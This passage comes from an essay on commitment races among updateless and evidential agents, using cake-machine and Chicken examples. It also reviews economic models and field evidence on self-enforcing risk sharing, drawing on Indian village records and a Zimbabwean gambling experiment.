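Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees but thinks the earlier self still had to choose which news its actions could depend on, and it chose while knowing very little. Agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently, and their policies may then clash. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this, because improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself.

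One of Soto's readers proposed that a driver who learns that the other is sure to dare should still dare occasionally, to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose a driver gains 1 by daring when the other swerves and loses 1 by swerving when the other dares. Both get 0 if both swerve, and each loses 10 in a crash. If the driver facing the bully dares one time in ten, he expects −0.1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both swerved. But she expects −1.9, when she would lose only 1 by always swerving. Soto asks why she should still dare once she knows that the other is committed. Agent 1 has the same difficulty with a vanilla machine. The bully might also have committed to punishing such resistance.

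Another reader suggested that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe, so that thinking would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also worries that some agents would still benefit from refusing to update on calculations, and that they might commit to refusing before anyone could agree on a common practice.

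Agents who never update can also be stuck with a bad bet for a long time. Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns a week after the counterfactual mugging and asks the woman for money again, based on the same coin toss. Judged by her original beliefs, the bet is as favourable as before, so she pays again, although she has known for a week how the coin landed.

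### Possibilities nobody had considered

Macé and colleagues try to make early commitments less dangerous with open-minded updatelessness. An open-minded agent reconsiders its original probabilities only when it thinks of a possibility for the first time, not when it learns which known possibility is true.

In Macé and colleagues' game of Chicken, this lets a clever opponent exploit Alice by making her think of crazy predictors. They also describe a safer variant, which reverts to the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. Under this variant, Alice always dares. If she now thinks that half of all predictors are crazy, she expects −5 from always daring, compared with −1 from swerving. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the exploitable version.

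Kokotajlo objected that the race would continue in another form, with agents hurrying to do outlandish things to change what others consider possible, and so what they would have committed to. Macé and colleagues replied that this only makes an agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the beginning. That is a good reason for Alice not to regret being open-minded, but it doesn't give her rivals a reason to stop. Kokotajlo does find it plausible that agents who ignore observations in this way would at least have a milder version of the problem.

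To see how open-mindedness would affect a compromise, suppose the cake agents adopt equal weights on day one, thinking that only strawberry and vanilla exist. On day two they learn that the machine also makes pistachio, which is worth 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. Equal weights give all the pistachio to agent 2. Agent 1 now asks what probability pistachio should have had on day one. If that probability is π, and the other two flavours were equally likely, equal weights were worth 2.2(1 − π) to agent 1 and no compromise was worth 1.5(1 − π) + π. Agent 1 should have accepted equal weights only if π was at most 41 percent.

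This gives agent 1 a principled reason to reopen the terms, which it didn't have when the machine made vanilla. But both agents estimate π after they know which of them gains from the answer. Agent 1 may honestly arrive at 50 percent and agent 2 at 20 percent. Neither can check the other's reasoning, and, as Gloor worries about people, either may be following a different rule from the one it thinks it is following.

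Demski's *Geometric UDT* of November 2025 limits the damage differently, by guaranteeing each hypothesis at least what it would get from an agent that updates normally. If agent 1 treats the two original flavours as separate hypotheses, this guarantee stops it from giving its cake away for nothing when the machine makes vanilla. But agent 1 would also have to give up the 2.2 it could have expected from the day-one terms. An agent that treats both flavours as a single hypothesis has no such protection, so the protection depends on how an agent divides up its beliefs.

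### Races between agents who can't see each other

Agents in distant parts of the universe can't observe each other's commitments, so they may have no reason to race to commit first. Soto accepts that no race arises if an agent believes the other's action is completely independent of its own. Partners in evidential cooperation don't believe this, but the kind of dependence between them discourages bullying. With the payoffs above, daring is better than swerving only if the other driver makes the same choice less than one time in six. A near-copy makes the same choice nearly every time, so an evidential agent swerves when facing one.

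A commitment race can occur only if a partner would give way in response to a commitment, which requires the partner to observe or predict it. Finnveden's no-prediction condition excludes both. But Kokotajlo thinks bargaining between distant agents would intensify the race, because he imagines many of them modelling each other's thoughts. If Treutlein is right that only superhuman AI systems could model each other this way, humans who cooperate on the basis of similarity alone have little to fear from such races, though their successors might have more.

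Even without rivals, an agent has to weigh the risk that the news will arrive before it has finished thinking. Suppose agent 1 could spend another week on the terms, with a one in ten chance that somebody reveals the flavour in the meantime. Fresh terms are worth 0.4 less than the day-one terms, so the delay lowers its expected value by about 0.04. But the week's thought might show that the evidence it already had made vanilla 80 percent likely, in which case equal weights would be worth 0.32 less to it than no compromise. On these figures, agent 1 should take the week if it thinks the chance of discovering such a mistake is more than about one in eight.

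## What does cooperation look like when nobody can bind themselves?

An agent that can't bind itself has to choose cooperation again at every step. The terms have to suit every party each time, because anyone who would do better alone can leave. Economists call this limited commitment and have used the idea to study wages, loans between countries and gifts between neighbours. People in these situations often keep to arrangements that no court enforces, even at a loss to themselves, because they expect to need each other again.

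### A new cake machine every day

Suppose agents 1 and 2 receive a new machine every day, with either flavour equally likely, and each sees what the other did the day before. They follow the day-one terms, so the agent that likes the day's flavour less gives its cake away. If one of them keeps a cake it should have given away, both permanently return to serving only themselves. Let δ be their discount factor, the value today of a unit of utility tomorrow.

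When the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 can give, which gets it nothing today and an expected 2.2 on every later day. Or it can keep its cake, which gets it 1 today and an expected 1.5 on every later day. Giving is at least as good if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot 2.2 \;\ge\; 1+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot 1.5 ,$$

which is true when δ is at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. Agent 1 may also discount tomorrow because the machines might stop coming. If it is otherwise perfectly patient, it gives as long as the chance of another machine tomorrow is at least 59 percent.

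The swap is harder to sustain than the day-one terms, even though it gives both agents something every day. Each agent is supposed to give whatever the flavour, so each is tempted to keep its cake and still receive the other's gift. With a vanilla machine, agent 2 would gain 2 by keeping its cake. The swap is worth only 0.3 a day more than no compromise, so δ has to be at least 0.87. Under the day-one terms, only one agent at a time is tempted, and the compromise is worth more in the long run.

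The threat to stop cooperating may not be credible. Once agent 1 has kept a cake, both agents would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and if agent 1 foresees this, the threat won't deter it. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) points to a way around this renegotiation problem, which is to use a punishment that hurts the offender and benefits the other party, who then has no reason to call it off. For example, agent 2 could keep its own cakes until agent 1 has given one away again. Agent 2 prefers this to forgiving agent 1 at once, and the punishment still deters agent 1 at the same discount factor of 0.59.

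### Weights that move only when someone would leave

The two grape growers show what happens when the parties aren't patient enough for the terms they would like best. Suppose frost hits exactly one of their valleys every spring. As before, the spared grower earns $10,000, the other earns nothing, and utility is the square root of spending. They can't sign a contract or save anything. (Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, uses the same example in other units.)

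If they share equally, the spared grower gets 70.7 this year instead of 100, but can expect 70.7 in every later year instead of 50. This keeps the spared grower sharing only if δ is at least about 0.586. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the frost spares Nadia. She would rather leave than give Piotr half, but he can keep her by accepting less. If the spared grower always keeps 64 percent, Nadia gets 80 this year and an average of 70 in later years, which is exactly as good for her as leaving. The growers lose very little, since an average of 70 a year is close to the 70.7 they would get from equal sharing.

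In the compromise utility function, the weight on Nadia's utility relative to Piotr's has risen from 1 to 4/3. If the frost spares her again next year, the weight stays at 4/3. When it spares Piotr, the weight drops to 3/4, which is just low enough to keep him cooperating.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, found this pattern in a model of a firm and a worker who can each walk away and trade at the going market wage. Around each market wage there is an interval of wages that both will accept. The contract wage stays the same while it lies inside the current interval, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in. Ligon and his coauthors prove a general version for two households. Let λ be the weight on the first household's utility relative to the second's. Each situation *s* has an interval that runs from $a_s$, where the first household is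 indifferent between staying and leaving, to $b_s$, where the second is. The best terms that nobody will leave then follow the rule

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} a_s & \text{if } \lambda_{\text{old}}<a_s\\ \lambda_{\text{old}} & \text{if } a_s\le\lambda_{\text{old}}\le b_s\\ b_s & \text{if } \lambda_{\text{old}}>b_s.\end{cases}$$

The weight doesn't return to its old value once the temptation has passed. A household that must give a lot today gets part of its reward as a slightly larger share for years to come. This makes it willing to give more now than it would if future shares didn't depend on the past.

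In one of their examples, two households normally earn 100 a year each, and each has a one in ten chance of losing half its income. Utility is the logarithm of consumption. Equal sharing can last if δ is above 0.965, and the households can't share at all if it is below 0.855. I calculate from their assumptions that when δ is 0.95, a household whose neighbour has a bad year gives 23.5 instead of the 25 that would equalize their consumption.

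In later years, the lender gets 2 back whenever both households have normal incomes. This works like a loan, except that repayments end as soon as only one household has a bad year. If that household is the borrower, it receives the same help as before and starts repaying again. If it is the lender, the old debt is cancelled and the two switch roles. Once a household reaches the point of leaving, earlier events no longer affect the terms.

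Whether the weights ever settle depends on how patient the parties are. Suppose the growers have a δ of 0.8 and start with terms that give Piotr only a quarter of each harvest. The first time the frost misses his crop, he would rather leave than accept that share, so it rises to 36 percent. After that, neither grower wants to leave, and the terms stay fixed. Kocherlakota (1996) proves in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that the weights settle whenever people are patient enough for some fixed division to last. Once the weights settle, the parties behave as if they had bound themselves. If they are too impatient for any fixed division to last, the weights keep moving forever, although the starting terms gradually stop mattering.

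Partial binding can help impatient parties. In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* (Karaivanov, 2026), an insurance platform can withhold a limited part of a person's income in escrow, which leaves that person less to gain by walking away. Escrow improves risk sharing and can make it complete, but it doesn't help when people can hide their income.

### Sharing in three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the model on six years of records from three farming villages in southern India, covering 34 households in Aurepalle and 36 each in Shirapur and Kanzara. If the households in a village shared all their risks, each one's spending on food and clothing would rise and fall with the village total, whatever happened to its own income. The economist Robert Townsend had already found that a household's own income mattered too.

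The test compared four accounts of how the villagers shared: no sharing, complete sharing, and limited commitment with and without a memory of past transfers. The researchers predicted each household's later consumption from its first-year consumption and later incomes. The table gives the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption.

| Village | No sharing | Complete sharing | Limited commitment, no memory | Limited commitment with memory |
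|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shirapur | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kanzara | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Limited commitment does best in every village, but memory adds very little. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that the option of leaving restricts what people share than they are for the exact rule for moving the weights.

The researchers fitted a second version of the model to predict changes in each household's share of consumption. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 13 percent as much in Kanzara, 12 percent in Shirapur and 28 percent in Aurepalle. This version predicted about 13 percent in all three. After subtracting its predictions, the researchers found no remaining link between consumption and income. But it also predicted much more inequality than the villages had,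 because rich households consumed less than they could have demanded.

Savings might explain part of the gap. The model leaves them out, although recorded incomes were 1.2 to 2.9 times consumption. People hiding things from each other might also contribute. In *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, Ligon and Schechter ran experiments in rural Paraguay and concluded that limited commitment alone couldn't explain how people shared there. Their results fit a combination of limited commitment and hidden investment.

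### Leaving after a win

Village records can't show what the same people would have done if they had been able to bind themselves. *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr 2003) reports an experiment that varied this ability among 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. On the first day, each villager chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour paid about 200. To decide the outcome, the villager guessed which of a researcher's hands held a blue counter.

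The next day, players in three villages simply repeated the game. In the other twenty, players could first form groups that would share all their winnings equally, and they had about a day to arrange this. In eight of these villages, nobody could leave their group. In six, members could leave in secret after learning their own result, and in the last six they could leave only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

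| Rule for leaving | Stayed out of groups | Winners who left their group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could leave | 31% | – |
| Leave in secret | 59% | 7 of 32 |
| Leave in public | 68% | 1 of 34 |

People who could bind themselves were much more willing to share, and they also took more risk. More than a quarter of people in the villages with binding groups chose one of the two riskiest gambles, compared with 10 to 13 percent elsewhere. Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps (2008) explain in *Risk sharing relations and enforcement mechanisms* that the researchers assigned villages to the rules at random, so the rules are a likely cause of these differences.

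Surprisingly, slightly fewer people joined when departures were public, even though publicity nearly stopped winners from leaving and so should have made groups safer. No group had more than five members. Barr suggests that people may have feared giving in to temptation and being shamed, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with a neighbour who left. Barr and Genicot (2008), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, likewise consider that punishing a neighbour also hurts the people who do it. In the repeated cake game, a threat that works does no harm because it never has to be carried out, but these villagers may have stayed away because of the threat itself.

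Of the 32 winners who could have left in secret, 25 stayed, even though there was no later round. This suggests that many people share even when they don't fear punishment, although the groups probably contained the villagers whom others trusted most. In four of the five villages where Barr could compare the groups with real patterns of help, the two matched better than chance would predict, but only at the 10 percent significance level.

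### Would everyone vote for new terms?

A compromise can also end because all its parties agree to replace it. In 1983, the economists Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson called a rule durable if the parties following it would never unanimously replace it after each had learned private facts.

When both cake agents can see that the machine makes vanilla, equal weights easily pass this test, because agent 2 would vote against any change.

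Suppose that before the flavour is public, each agent privately receives a clue that is right 80 percent of the time. Agent 1's clue points to vanilla and agent 2's to strawberry, so each expects to be the one who gives. They could agree to drop the compromise for the day. Agent 1 would then gain 1 unit of utility with a vanilla machine and lose 2.4 with a strawberry machine, so based only on its own clue, it expects to gain 0.32. Agent 2 makes the same calculation with the flavours reversed.

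But agent 1 should consider what it would learn if agent 2 voted yes. Agent 2 would do so only if its clue pointed to strawberry, in which case the two clues cancel out and both flavours are equally likely again. Agent 1 would then lose 0.7 on average by dropping the compromise, so it should vote no, and so should agent 2. The compromise survives even though each agent, going by its own clue alone, would prefer to drop it for the day.

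Durability in this sense protects a compromise only against changes that need everyone's consent. This makes it a useful test for a constitution or a contract that a court will enforce until all the parties release each other. It doesn't stop agent 1 from keeping its own cake, because agent 1 can do that without agent 2's consent.

### When a subgroup would do better alone

With three or more parties, some may leave a compromise together. Suppose two players can produce 10 units of utility and divide them as they like. A third player adds 3 units if it joins, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution divides the 13 units equally, so each player gets about 4.33. The first two could get 5 each by leaving together. The compromise holds only if the third player receives no more than the 3 units it contributes.

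In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no subgroup can improve on for all its members. The equal split of the 13 units lies outside it. Treutlein asks whether the core contains any outcomes, which depends on what a departing subgroup expects everyone else to do. If it expects the others to choose whichever of their own efficient compromises is worst for it, the core always contains at least one outcome, provided that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others.

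If a subgroup expects the others to go back to serving only themselves, there may be no stable outcome. Two players who cooperate can harm a third without meaning to. For example, if two players' projects happen to benefit a third, and the two agree to switch to projects that only they care about, the third ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The third player then has no reason to accept terms based on what it would get without any cooperation. Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using the outcome without cooperation as the disagreement point, and suggests a different disagreement point that guarantees stability.

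Village households that share risk face the same issue. In the standard model, a household that breaks the agreement is on its own afterwards. Bold and Broer's *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* instead lets people who leave a large group form smaller ones. This makes leaving more attractive, so the model must also determine how large a group can be before part of it splits off.

### Partners who never meet

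A distant partner never learns whether agent 1 gave its cake away, so it can't respond to a broken promise. Agent 1 can therefore keep every cake without affecting what it receives. If agent 1 is a causal decision theorist, it stops giving, no matter how patient it is or how many machines are still to come.

For an evidential agent, the correlation between decisions has to replace punishment as the reason to cooperate. If the agent keeps its cake, that is evidence that partners facing the mirror image of its choice keep theirs. With half of the machines making vanilla, the correlation has to reach the earlier threshold of 0.42 for the agent to give its cake away. Patience no longer matters in the same way, because the partners aren't responding to agent 1's gift and may have sent their help long ago.

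In Treutlein's dependency equilibria, each agent believes that if it acted selfishly, the others would too. This belief supports the compromise much as a threat would, but nobody carries out a punishment. The belief is reasonable only if the agents really do think alike, and an agent can't strengthen the correlation between their choices by resolving to be stricter. Villagers can choose their punishments, adding public shame or a hearing before the village council if the usual one is too weak. They also don't need to think alike, since a neighbour who thinks completely differently can still refuse to help next year.

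The rule for moving the weights is also hard to apply to distant agents. The growers can both see where the frost struck, so they change the weight at the same moment and by the same amount. If a distant agent learned something in private and raised the weight on its own utility, its partners wouldn't know. The agent and its partners would then be maximising different sums, which would lose some of the gains from cooperation. Agents could follow the rule only for news that all of them receive or can work out.

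They could instead agree at the start on terms that no agent would want to abandon, whatever it later learns. With a single cake machine, this again limits each agent to about 1.87 in expectation. Agents who meet every day can reach 2.2 without binding themselves, because the one who gives today can expect to be rewarded on later days. Two agents with a single machine and no later days have to compensate the loser out of today's cake.

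Splitting off needs neither communication nor punishment, so it remains possible across any distance. If two kinds of agents would do better with only each other, each can work out that smaller compromise on its own. Treutlein expects this to create a difficult problem, because every agent would have to work out which group the others were choosing. An agent that guessed wrong would give its cakes to agents that had left it out of their compromise.
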